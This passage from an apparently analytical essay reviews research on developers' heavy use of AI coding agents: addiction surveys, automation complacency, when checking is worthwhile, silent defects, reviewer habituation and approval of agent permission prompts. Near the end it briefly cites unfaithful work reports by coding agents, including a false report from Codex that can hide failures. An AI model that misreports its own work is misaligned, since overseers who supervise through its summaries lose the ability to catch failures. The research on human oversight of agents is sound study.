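Outside software, LeadDev reports that ActivTrak, which analyses workplace behaviour, found that productive hours among 163,638 employees rose by 46% on Saturdays and 58% on Sundays between 2023 and 2025. These increases could amount to only minutes if people rarely worked weekends before, and LeadDev notes that changes in business and workplace culture may explain part of them. None of these records show whether people had wanted to stop.

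### The survey of 119 practitioners

The survey by de Souza Santos and colleagues asked about control more directly. The researchers recruited software practitioners from 17 countries, mainly through the online research platform Prolific. Data scientists were the largest group (34 people), and 28 respondents had more than ten years' experience. They used screening questions and attention checks to filter out unsuitable respondents and careless answers.

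The questionnaire had 18 questions about behaviour: five on dependence, three on overreliance and ten on addiction. All but one used a scale from "never" to "very often". The researchers wrote the questions based on earlier research instead of adapting an established scale. Two software engineers, two researchers and a psychologist commented on drafts, and the psychologist checked that the wording did not suggest a diagnosis.

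Most respondents often thought about using the tools and planned to use them more. More than half answered "often" or "very often" to each of the addiction questions about spending longer with the tools than intended and feeling restless without them. Mid-level professionals scored highest on time spent and difficulty cutting down. Entry-level staff scored slightly higher than the others on restlessness and irritability, and senior staff stood out for using the tools to deal with stress.

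The written answers about a day without the tools sound much calmer. Thirty-five people expected little or no effect, and one of them said they would switch to Google and Stack Overflow. Nineteen others gave answers that the researchers classed as overreliance, such as saying they would wait until the tool came back. Only a few expressed any emotion, calling such a day "tedious", "annoying" or "draining".

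Part of the conflict probably comes from questions that people can answer "often" for quite ordinary reasons.

| Behaviour in the question | As a sign of compulsion | As ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Using the tools for longer than intended | She could not stop | The first answers were wrong, so the job took longer |
| Planning to rely on them less but failing | She lacks control | Her deadlines or her employer leave little choice |
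| Feeling restless without them | Withdrawal | She is worried about finishing on time |
| Using them to cope with stress about work | Escape | She gets help with the task that is causing the stress |

Every question is also worded so that "very often" counts as a sign of a problem. A person who tends to choose high answers will therefore look dependent, overreliant and addicted at once. This may have happened here, because high answers were common on almost every question. A clear majority even said that they frequently ignored colleagues or meetings and trusted language models to do their work, which is hard to take literally.

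But the written answers don't rule out addiction either. Someone who prompts until two in the morning on a hobby project might truthfully answer that a day at work without the tools would change little, just as a gambler might about a day when the casino is closed. The researchers have published their data, so anyone could check how the 35 people who expected little effect answered the questions about failing to cut down.

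De Souza Santos and colleagues say they wanted to explore the range of people's experiences, not to estimate how common each one is. The survey therefore doesn't show that more than half of developers have signs of addiction, or that almost none do.

### Whether to call heavy use an addiction

Psychologists disagree about whether "AI addiction" is a useful idea. Researchers who study it usually adapt questionnaires on gaming or internet use, whose criteria came from substance and behavioural disorders. These include preoccupation, needing more use to get the same satisfaction, distress when the activity is unavailable, and loss of control. Supporters can point out that people with high scores on one such questionnaire, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, also tend to report more depression and distress.

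Critics, including Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues in a 2025 article, object to treating intensive use as a disorder without clear evidence of impaired control, distress and harm to daily life. Their objection is especially strong for work tools. A developer may spend more time using an agent each month because it can do more of her job, and may get irritable during an outage because she has a deadline. Both look like symptoms on a questionnaire designed for an activity with no practical purpose.

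Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, provide rare longitudinal evidence. In August 2025, they surveyed 114 American adults who had reported a year earlier why they used conversational AI. Problematic use was uncommon. The average score was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint.

People who were more strongly motivated to use AI, whatever their reason, reported more problematic use a year later. Their purpose in using it seemed to matter more than how often they used it. In separate analyses, emotional use accounted for about 60% of the link between overall motivation and problematic use, and frequency of use accounted for about 18%. This resembles the finding that dark flow is associated with depression, and it raises the question of whether a developer who prompts all night is also avoiding something.

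The study has several weaknesses as evidence about coding agents. The participants were not selected as developers, and those who dropped out before the follow-up had been more impulsive and more likely to report a mental-health condition. Suh and colleagues measured emotional use at the same time as problematic use, so either could have led to the other. One of their two questions about emotional use asked whether people turned to AI "to overcome certain difficulties", which could also describe fixing a bug. Their score for problematic use also left out failed attempts to cut down, one of the clearest signs of impaired control, because another scale in the survey covered something similar.

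The developers' accounts show why the ability to stop matters more than the number of hours worked. Naz Avo, a software company founder, skipped sleep and neglected his friends for a couple of months, then decided to close his laptop by six every day and reports that his work improved. He had clearly been overdoing it, but he kept to a limit once he set one. Chuck's naps in the car suggest that his habit is doing him some harm, but LeadDev does not say whether he has tried to stop, and neither account is enough for a diagnosis.

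### Other reasons for long hours

The simplest alternative explanation is that agents are useful. An agent can make it worth starting a project that was previously too much trouble. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), respondents described using agents for unfamiliar work, exploration and tasks they would otherwise have put off. Only one of 44 said that the work would have happened anyway, but more slowly. Someone with a list of such projects can save time on each and still work longer overall. The usefulness of agents would also explain why some developers in METR's trial refused to work without AI.

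Novelty may also explain part of it. Sims expects the ill effects to fade along with the excitement, and Avo's worst period followed the release of new tools. But vendors release new models every few months, which could keep renewing the excitement.

Some developers work longer because their employers expect more. He et al. mention that Shopify made effective AI use "a fundamental expectation" of its staff and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. Lauren Peate, who runs Multitudes, thinks such expectations contributed to the extra hours in her company's data, since developers told interviewers that they felt pressure to get more done. But employer pressure can't explain all of the extra work. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, found that employees at one technology company began prompting during lunch and breaks even though the company did not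 require them to use AI. Celebi also says that nobody told him to work late.

People can also put pressure on themselves. Chuck feels he is racing others, and that somebody else will build his ideas within months if he doesn't. In Coddy Tech's survey, 74% of developers believed AI improved their chances of a raise or promotion. Avo felt guilty about closing his laptop before he had used up his daily limits, which he saw as leaving potential unused. That guilt comes from prepaying for a fixed amount of use, so he would feel it even if every prompt worked.

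These explanations predict different things about when the long hours should end.

| Explanation | When the long hours should end |
|---|---|
| Usefulness | When another hour no longer produces anything the user values |
| Novelty | After some months with the same tools |
| Employer pressure | When the employer relaxes its targets, though hobby projects may continue |
| Fear of falling behind | When competitors slow down or the user feels secure |
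| Compulsion | Not reliably, even after harm and serious attempts to cut down |

To tell absorption from compulsion, researchers could ask developers before each evening session when they plan to stop, record when they do, and ask the next day whether the extra time was worth it. Working past the planned time would not be enough to show compulsion, since developers have a good reason to stay when an agent suddenly gets a project working. It would be much stronger evidence if they had tried to change but still repeatedly worked late and regretted it. Following the same people for a year, through changes of model, job and workload, would help to separate novelty and pressure from a lasting loss of control.

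Even clear evidence of compulsion would not establish claim A, because people could also become compulsive users of an agent that nearly always works. To test the claim, researchers would need to look at the turns just before each planned stopping time. If people stay longest after a run of successes, momentum explains this better than intermittent reward does. If they stay longest after a mix of successes and failures, claim A becomes more plausible, though they may just want to finish fixing a bug.

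## How unpredictable reliability affects checking

According to claim B, unpredictable success makes people check an agent's work less. Research on cockpit automation gives some reason to expect the opposite. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* that people missed more of an automated system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it changed every ten minutes.

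### Constant and variable reliability in a flight simulator

In two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while a computer monitored the gauges and corrected any faults. The computer sometimes missed a fault, and participants then had to notice it themselves.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the design in more detail and gives results for 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults at unpredictable times. In the constant condition, the computer caught 14 of them (87.5%) in every block for half the participants and 9 (56.25%) for the other half. In the variable condition, it alternated between the two rates. In both conditions, the computer missed an average of 4.5 faults per block, leaving them for the participant to catch.

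The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but the variable group caught significantly more faults in every later one. After the fourth block, the variable group caught over 80% of faults, while the constant group's rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the automatic correction. The constant group then improved but still caught fewer faults than the variable group. Within the constant group, people whose computer had been catching 56% of faults did not differ significantly from those whose computer had been catching 87.5%, though such a small experiment could easily have missed a difference.

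The researchers had predicted this result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's suggestion that people form a view of a device when they first use it and stop questioning that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. Changes in reliability would keep them questioning it.

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, so that its failures go unnoticed. It seems to depend on how people divide their attention. When watching the gauges was their only task, participants in the 1993 study caught the faults that the automation missed very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was constant. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes complacency as a shift of attention towards tasks a person has to do by hand. In the studies it cites, moving the automated task to the centre of the screen didn't prevent complacency.

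*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, in which people follow wrong advice from a decision aid or fail to act because the aid gave no warning.

Developers divide their attention in a similar way when they run several agents at once or answer email while one is working. A developer who only watches a single agent is more like the participants who only had to watch the gauges.

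### Changing success rates and random failures

The flight-simulator result offers little reassurance about erratic coding agents because the variable condition is a poor model of them. Participants in both conditions couldn't predict whether the computer would catch the next fault. Those whose computer always caught 9 faults in 16 became complacent even though each outcome was almost as uncertain as a coin flip, so random failures alone weren't enough to keep them alert.

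In the variable condition, the success rate changed every ten minutes and stayed fixed in between. A coding agent that succeeds on 80% of prompts, with failures scattered at random, corresponds to the constant condition. The variable condition is more like an agent that works well in one part of a project and badly in another, or one that gets worse as a long session fills its context window.

The faults were also easy to recognise, because the pointer on the affected gauge moved off centre. If a participant missed a fault, the simulator corrected it after ten seconds. A silent defect in code, by contrast, doesn't look wrong and remains until someone finds it.

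Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, studied something closer to variation from one prompt to the next. Students had two seconds to decide whether a shape was more like a circle or an ellipse, and on some trials a computer aid suggested an answer. One aid was right 82% of the time and another 50%, and each had its own avatar on the screen.

In the first experiment, students used each aid in a separate session. They made significantly more mistakes when the better aid was wrong than when it was right. Whether the worse aid was right or wrong made no significant difference, so students had apparently learned to ignore it. In the second experiment, 36 students saw both aids in random order. Wrong suggestions led to more mistakes overall, with no clear difference between the two aids. Zhang and colleagues suggest that students found it hard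 to keep track of each aid's record and tried to judge every suggestion separately.

Mixing good and bad help therefore didn't protect people from the bad help. A user whose coding agent is excellent at some tasks and poor at others may have the same difficulty if she can't judge its record on each kind of task separately. The comparison is loose, though, because the students had almost no time to check anything and learned the right answer after every trial. Zhang and colleagues also excluded four students from the first experiment for being wrong more than half the time when the better aid misled them on difficult shapes. They took this as a sign that the four weren't engaged, but these may have been the students who trusted the aid most.

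### When a check is worth its cost

Checking less is not always a mistake. Let $p$ be the chance that a piece of work contains a defect, $d$ the chance that a check finds it, $L$ the time lost if nobody does, and $C$ the time the check takes. A check is worth making if

$$p \times d \times L > C.$$

Suppose a ten-minute check finds 70% of defects.

| Chance of a defect | Time lost if it is missed | Expected saving from the check | Worth ten minutes? |
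|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 120 minutes | 25.2 minutes | Yes |
| 5% | 120 minutes | 4.2 minutes | No |
| 5% | 1,200 minutes | 42 minutes | Yes |

If an agent's defect rate falls from 30% to 5%, its user should stop making this check on small jobs. That would not be overreliance, but she would be relying on the agent too much if she also stopped checking changes to the code that issues refunds, where a mistake could take up days of her time.

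*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked less when the stakes were low, time was short or the AI had been doing well. One said that once they knew it was doing a good job, "then I become mindless".

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses the same factors in a formal model and extends it to several rounds of checking. In the last row of the table, a first check that finds nothing lowers the chance of a defect from 5% to about 1.6%. A second check would then save 13 minutes on average and a third only 4, so the user should check twice and stop. This assumes each check has an independent chance of finding the defect, so it doesn't apply to running the same example twice, which would find nothing new.

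The timing of checks matters too. Current agents usually ask for confirmation at the end of a task, but users may want to know about a problem sooner. If a shopping agent fails to replace an out-of-stock item early on, for example, the user may want to know before it finishes the order. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) presents a model that schedules confirmations during a task to minimise the total time.

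A 5% defect rate is realistic for current coding agents. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten of them on requests drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The agents completed an average of 95% of requests when working on one at a time. They submitted their work as finished once their own tests passed, and hidden tests then found the remaining mistakes.

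Cuadron and Gupta also gave the agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the one before. On average, only 51% of the chains ended with everything working. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from clean code. Claude Opus 5 completed 96% of requests when no earlier request had failed, but 61% when three or more had. Part of that gap arises because difficult projects accumulate more failures. But agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when given the same requests on the original developers' code instead of the broken code, so the earlier mistakes themselves caused much of the gap.

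A missed defect can therefore take up far more time than fixing it would. At a 5% defect rate, a ten-minute check saves time on average if a missed defect would take up more than just under five hours ($10/(0.05 \times 0.7) \approx 286$ minutes). A small bug in a throwaway script won't take up that much time, but one that spoils a dozen later requests easily could. A user who considers each request separately may keep skipping checks that would have been worthwhile for the project as a whole.

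Quick checks may add very little. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models to judge whether finished code was correct, the models were right only 53% of the time, so asking an agent "is this right?" is hardly worth the time. The agents' own tests barely lowered the chance of a missed mistake. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) notes that developers rarely write tests before prompting. If the AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests are not independent evidence, because the same misunderstanding can appear in both.

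### How people learn an agent's reliability

To apply the checking rule, a user needs some idea of how often the agent is wrong. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, studied how people form such estimates by reanalysing three experiments in which students identified ships with the help of an automated adviser. After every decision, the students learned whether the adviser had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. The adviser's reliability changed at certain points without warning.

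On average, the estimates moved towards the true reliability, but they lagged behind it and never quite reached it. The latest result had a large effect on them. Strickland and colleagues compared eight models of how people might update their estimates, and a model with two running estimates fitted best in seven of the eight conditions. Both estimates follow the learning equation given earlier for reward prediction errors, but one changes slowly and the other quickly. In this model, the person normally uses the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the two are far enough apart, since a large gap suggests that the reliability has changed.

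The example below uses average values from one group of students. The user starts out thinking that her agent succeeds 95% of the time. Her slow estimate moves 3% of the way towards each new result, her fast estimate moves 35% of the way, and she switches when the two estimates differ by more than 30 percentage points.

| Latest result | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | The user's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
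| Before the failure | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| One failure | 92% | 62% | 62% |
| One success after it | 92% | 75% | 92% |

A single success removes nearly all the alarm caused by a single failure. The exact numbers are only a rough guide, because the gap after the failure is only just large enough to trigger the switch, and someone with a slightly higher threshold would hardly react. People also differ a lot. In some conditions, up to 47% of the students with clear results were best fitted by a model in which they learned nothing.

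In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people's trust depended on how reliable the automation was at first and did not follow later changes, even though they received immediate feedback on their performance. Better estimates of reliability don't necessarily lead to better checking, either. In an experiment cited by Zhang and colleagues, there was no evidence that people who adjusted their estimates as reliability changed were better at spotting the automation's failures.

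The more important difference from coding is that the students always learned whether the adviser had been right, while a coding agent's user often doesn't. Suppose that, in every 100 tasks, an agent fails visibly on 2 and leaves silent defects in another 10. If the user checks nothing, her estimate of the agent's reliability will settle near 98%, although the true figure is 88%. If she checks everything and catches the defects in 7 of those 10 tasks, she will see 9 failures and estimate 91%.

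How much a user checks an agent's work affects her estimate of its reliability, which in turn affects how much she checks. If she skips checks for a few weeks because she is busy, she will see fewer failures, which will seem to confirm that the checks were unnecessary. Some defects will appear later, perhaps when a customer complains, but by then she may not connect them with the agent. She can come to rely on the agent too much by learning sensibly from incomplete evidence, even without any intermittent reward.

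People also have trouble telling which results need checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people made decisions with the help of a language model and could check its answers by searching the web or following links. When they weren't shown how uncertain the model was, they did not check wrong answers significantly more than right ones. Some ways of displaying that uncertainty helped, which is one reason to consider changing the tools.

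### An experiment with silent defects

The main experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, published in October 2026, tested how well people catch silent defects in code. Its 36 participants had a mean age of 25. Six described themselves as beginners in Python, 23 as intermediate and 7 as advanced. Each participant used a coding agent to write six short functions in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a silent defect and one with a visible failure.

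Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They could move on only after the code passed a set of automated checks. According to the instructions, these checks covered basic functionality and did not guarantee that every requirement was met. The checks detected only the visible failures, and a comment then explained the problem.

Two of the 216 tasks had no usable outcome. Of the rest, 71 had silent defects, and participants fixed the defect in 28 of them (39%). Advanced programmers fixed 57%, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%. Participants who had used agents more did no better.

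Few participants simply accepted the code. They nearly always did some checking of their own, but it often tested the wrong thing.

| Stage | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| The participant went beyond the required checks | 65 |
| The participant tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The test produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

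Participants fixed the other two defects in less targeted ways, one of them by reading the code. In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, and the planted defect made the code ignore refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed this, because the balance should have been zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not have. Five times, participants produced evidence that revealed a defect but didn't realise what it meant.

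Participants' confidence hardly varied with whether they fixed a defect or missed it. In the first round, the average rating was 4.30 out of 5 for defects they fixed and 4.12 for those they missed. In the second, it was 4.22 and 3.94. Of the 43 misses, 34 (79%) came with a rating of 4 or 5. Participants weren't necessarily too confident overall, though. If nearly all the other functions ended up correct, about 80% of the final code was right, and a rating of 4 was reasonable for a typical task.

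Participants had a slightly better sense of how thoroughly they had checked. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught it. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But part of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so this doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped those who missed it.

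The tasks gave participants little reason to be careful. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more in serious work. Under the checking rule, missing defects in code that nobody will use can be reasonable. But a person who skips a check on purpose should be less sure of the result, and most participants who missed a defect were no less sure.

The results also depend on which defects the researchers chose. Participants caught 75% of the silent defects in the task about charges and refunds but 8% in another task. The overall catch rate of 39% is therefore not an estimate of how many silent defects developers catch at work, where code is longer and reviewers may know it better.

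### After a visible failure

Some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues had interviewed said an obvious failure made them careful again. One said that when an AI cited an article that didn't exist, it "snapped me out of it". The experiment tested whether a visible failure makes people more careful on their next piece of work.

Overall, participants caught silent defects at about the same rate whether the defects came before the visible failure in a round (38.9%) or after it (40%). This is only weak evidence that visible failures have no effect, because each person saw the three kinds of function in the same order in both rounds. By the second round, everyone had already seen a visible failure, including those in the "before" group.

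The researchers then looked at what happened between the visible failure and the silent defect.

| What came before the silent defect | Participants | Defects caught |
|---|---|---|
| A visible failure, immediately before | 12 | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| A visible failure, then one correct function | 6 | 1 of 11 (9.1%) |

The difference was just statistically significant ($p = 0.046$) and remained so after adjustment for task difficulty. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful but that a single success may undo the effect. The two-estimate learning model would predict this for some users.

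The sample is too small to rely on. Only six people had a correct function in between, and two more catches would have raised their catch rate from 9% to 27%. The researchers call the finding suggestive rather than conclusive.

The pattern is also odd. If people became more careful after a failure and then returned to normal, the second group should have caught roughly the 39% of defects that people caught before a failure, but it caught far fewer. Perhaps a success after a failure makes people feel that the problem is over, so they check even less than before. It seems at least as likely that these six participants were unusually bad at finding the defects. The other group's 50% is not far above 39%, so most of the difference between the groups comes from these six people's poor results.

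A different kind of feedback, showing participants after the first round whether their three functions had actually worked, had a clearer effect. Participants caught 28% of silent defects before seeing these results and 51% afterwards. They went beyond the required checks about equally often in both rounds, but recognised the defect more often in the second. One participant had thought all three functions were fine. After learning that one had failed, they checked more thoroughly because "there might be a trap in the questions". Practice could also explain the improvement, since every participant saw the results before the second round. Average confidence on tasks with silent defects barely fell after participants saw the results, from 4.17 to 4.09.

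### Visible and silent failures

Unpredictability seems to keep people checking only when they see the failures. In the flight simulator, a glance at the right gauge could reveal a fault, and people who experienced changes in reliability stayed alert. In the ship-identification experiments, people adjusted their estimates because they learned about every error. When a coding agent's defects are silent, the agent can be highly erratic and still look consistent, so its failures give the user no reason to check more. Parasuraman and Riley likewise list the salience of a system's indicators among the factors that affect monitoring, along with workload, reliability and consistency.

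This explanation combines results from very different tasks, and nobody has tested it directly with coding agents. Dissanayake and colleagues gave every participant the same mix of correct functions, silent defects and visible failures, so their experiment shows how people handle each kind of result. It doesn't show whether they would have checked more or less with a more predictable agent.

Even if visible failures encourage checking, they are a poor guide to how much checking is needed. Suppose two agents each leave silent defects in 5 of 100 tasks, but the first also fails visibly on 30 tasks and the second on only 2. Among the results that look successful, 5 of 70 (7%) are defective with the first agent and 5 of 98 (5%) with the second. The user therefore has almost the same reason to check both agents' work, even though she sees the first fail on nearly every third task and the second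 on only one in 50.

An improvement that removes only a coding agent's visible failures could make users less careful. They would waste less time on failed attempts, but they would also have fewer reminders to look for the silent defects that remain.

The agent's reports affect which failures the user sees. According to interviews cited in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), developers often supervise agents after the fact, through the agents' outputs, explanations and summaries of changes. A false report, like the one Codex gave Dan Luu, can therefore hide a failure that the user would otherwise notice at once.

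## How review and approval change with experience

The experiments on checking lasted a few hours at most, so they can't show what happens when people work with coding agents for months. Records of real use give some idea. They cover decisions about whether to accept an agent's finished code and whether to approve its actions, such as running a command. People with more experience seem more permissive about both, but it is hard to tell whether they have become careless or have learned when to trust agents.

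### Four hundred reviewers of agents' code

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents on fairly popular open-source projects. These reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025, mostly of code from GitHub Copilot, Devin, Codex and Cursor. The researchers sorted the reviews by how many the reviewer had already done and divided them into ten groups.

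| | Least experienced tenth | Most experienced tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approvals rose by about half and comments fell by 22%. Comparing the first half of each person's reviews with the second half shows a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Only 52% of reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate stayed stable commented about as much as before.

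Yu and colleagues checked whether something other than experience could explain the rise in approvals. Approvals of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approvals of human-written pull requests on the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers did not seem to become more lenient towards everyone. The median size of pull requests hardly changed, so a shift to smaller ones is an unlikely explanation. Among people who reviewed several agents, approvals rose by 9 to 10 points for each of Copilot, Devin and Codex, so the rise is unlikely to come from one agent improving. In a statistical model that included both experience and calendar date, approval rose with experience and barely changed with the date.

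### Better code or less careful reviewers

Yu and colleagues consider three interpretations. Good results may have taught reviewers to trust agents more, or a growing backlog may have pushed them towards approval. Reviewers may also have habituated, meaning they stopped looking closely after many uneventful reviews. The researchers favour habituation because they think reviewers who had simply learned to trust agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely.

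This argument is weak. Under the checking rule described earlier, a reviewer who learns that an agent makes fewer mistakes has good reason to inspect its code less. Comments are also a poor measure of inspection, since people comment mostly when they find something to criticise. If the code improves, a reviewer can read every line and still comment less and approve more.

The controls don't rule out the possibility that the agents' code improved. All four agents received updates during 2025, which could explain why reviewers became more lenient towards several agents but not towards people. The effects of experience and date are hard to separate because reviewers gain experience as time passes, and half of them did 17 reviews or fewer. Experience can also improve the code itself, because a reviewer who assigns work to the agent may learn which tasks it does well and how to describe them.

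Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. If 28% of submissions deserved approval throughout the seven months, and approvals rose from 28% to 42%, reviewers had started to approve about a fifth of the bad submissions. But if the share that deserved approval also rose to 42%, they may have made no mistakes. To find out, researchers would have to follow the approved code and count how much of it later caused bugs or had to be removed.

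These figures also count reviews, and one pull request can go through several. The share of approvals can therefore rise even if reviewers accept the same code in the end. For example, one review in three is an approval if an agent needs two rounds of comments before reviewers approve its code, but one in two is if it needs only one round. Most of the rise in approvals did come from a fall in reviews that only commented, from 61% to 52%.

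Little evidence supports the backlog explanation. The median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which may reflect longer queues. But reviewers were not clearly more likely to approve pull requests that had waited longer, and nobody recorded how long reviewers spent reading the code.

### Permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in manual mode. About half of active command-line users had also written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses prompts.

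An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people are careless, because a careful user would also approve about that many commands if at least 97% were harmless. Reading every prompt may not be worth the time. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and reading each prompt properly takes ten seconds, a user will spend almost three hours reading for every dangerous command. That is too much for a hobby project with a good backup, but probably worth it for a database that customers depend on.

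Anthropic also ran an experiment that gives better evidence of inattention. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

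The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who clicked through prompts fastest may have been the most likely to reach the fiftieth. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly.

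Fatigue can explain only part of the problem, because more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even early in the session. They may have brought the habit from other tools, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes and 3% of its permission prompts. These figures are not directly comparable, because rejecting a plan often just means asking for a different approach. But the higher rate for plans does suggest that the same people still exercise judgment when they have a real choice.

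### Careful with code, less careful with commands

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about code review and action approval. Half used agents daily, and the median respondent had a year of experience with them. The survey listed seven types of action, including running destructive commands, reading passwords and other sensitive files, and accessing the internet. For each type, 21% to 36% of respondents said they often approved it without close review, and 64% said so for at least one type.

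People who reviewed code carefully were not much more careful about approving the agent's actions. Of the 105 respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other 97. The difference could easily be due to chance, though the sample is too small to rule out a real one. Inspecting diffs, which show exactly which lines of code changed, seemed to matter more. Developers who did this were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, including destructive commands.

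Of the respondents who had heard of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not heard of any. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Knowing about these problems probably doesn't make people careless, since those who follow security news may be more honest about their habits or may use agents for more kinds of work. Still, the result gives little reason to expect warnings alone to make developers more careful.

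Half the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. This is overreliance if the code matters, but they attributed it to lack of time, not excitement about the agent's successes. Sixty-nine percent thought that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

The survey has the usual weaknesses of self-reports, and participants answered it only once, so it can't show whether they became less careful with experience. Approving familiar, low-risk actions without close review can also be sensible. Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspiciously fast responses and those that failed attention checks. This probably improved the data but may also have removed some genuine respondents.

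### Watching instead of approving every step

A user who stops approving each step may still supervise the agent by watching it work and stepping in when something goes wrong, as 57% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they did. This may even be better supervision, because each permission prompt covers one command, while many problems only become clear over several steps. Respondents most often intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), and only 34% cited a risky or destructive command.

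Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent but have moved from approving its actions to actively monitoring them.

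The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of monitoring than it seems. A user in manual mode can redirect the agent whenever it asks for permission, so she has less need to interrupt it. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped the agent because they already had what they needed. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would require more intervention.

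The comparison may also reflect differences between people. All the users signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later, so a user with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Someone who uses an agent this much may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interventions could fall because attentive users see that the agent needs less help, or because users are paying less attention, so the total number is a poor measure of the quality of supervision. A more useful measure would be how often users intervene in turns that are going wrong, compared with turns that are going well.

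Some developers in the vibe-coding videos supervised closely, and Sarkar and Drosos conclude that the developers mostly avoided overtrust. One often rejected suggestions that used nonexistent functions. Another insisted on reviewing even a simple information page before she published it, which led a viewer to complain that "code review is not vibe coding". But the videos show only four developers, each working on a single project rather than using an agent for months.

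One of the four accepted code with little inspection from the start. He doubted that the agent could produce a complex animation, and when it did, he was amazed and trusted it more. An unexpected success may therefore reduce checking, but this could be because the user has learned something new about what the agent can do, without anything like the pull of a gambling win.

The same person can also become habituated and sensibly change her method. She may have good reason to stop reading routine prompts, then stop noticing the rare dangerous one. Neither explanation depends on intermittent rewards. None of these studies varied how predictable an agent's success was, so none directly tests whether unpredictability makes people check less. In the experiment with testers, attention was lowest after a long run of prompts that gave no cause for alarm. This looks more like automation complacency,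 which steady performance encourages, than like a gambler waiting for an uncertain win.

### A trial of learning with AI

Checking also requires skill, which people may lose or never acquire if an AI does most of the work. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly. More than half had been coding for seven years or longer. They all had to learn Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, which none of them had used before.

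The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to work with a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code. The others worked without AI. Both groups had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks and then took a 14-question quiz without AI. The quiz tested whether they understood the concepts and could read code and find errors in it.

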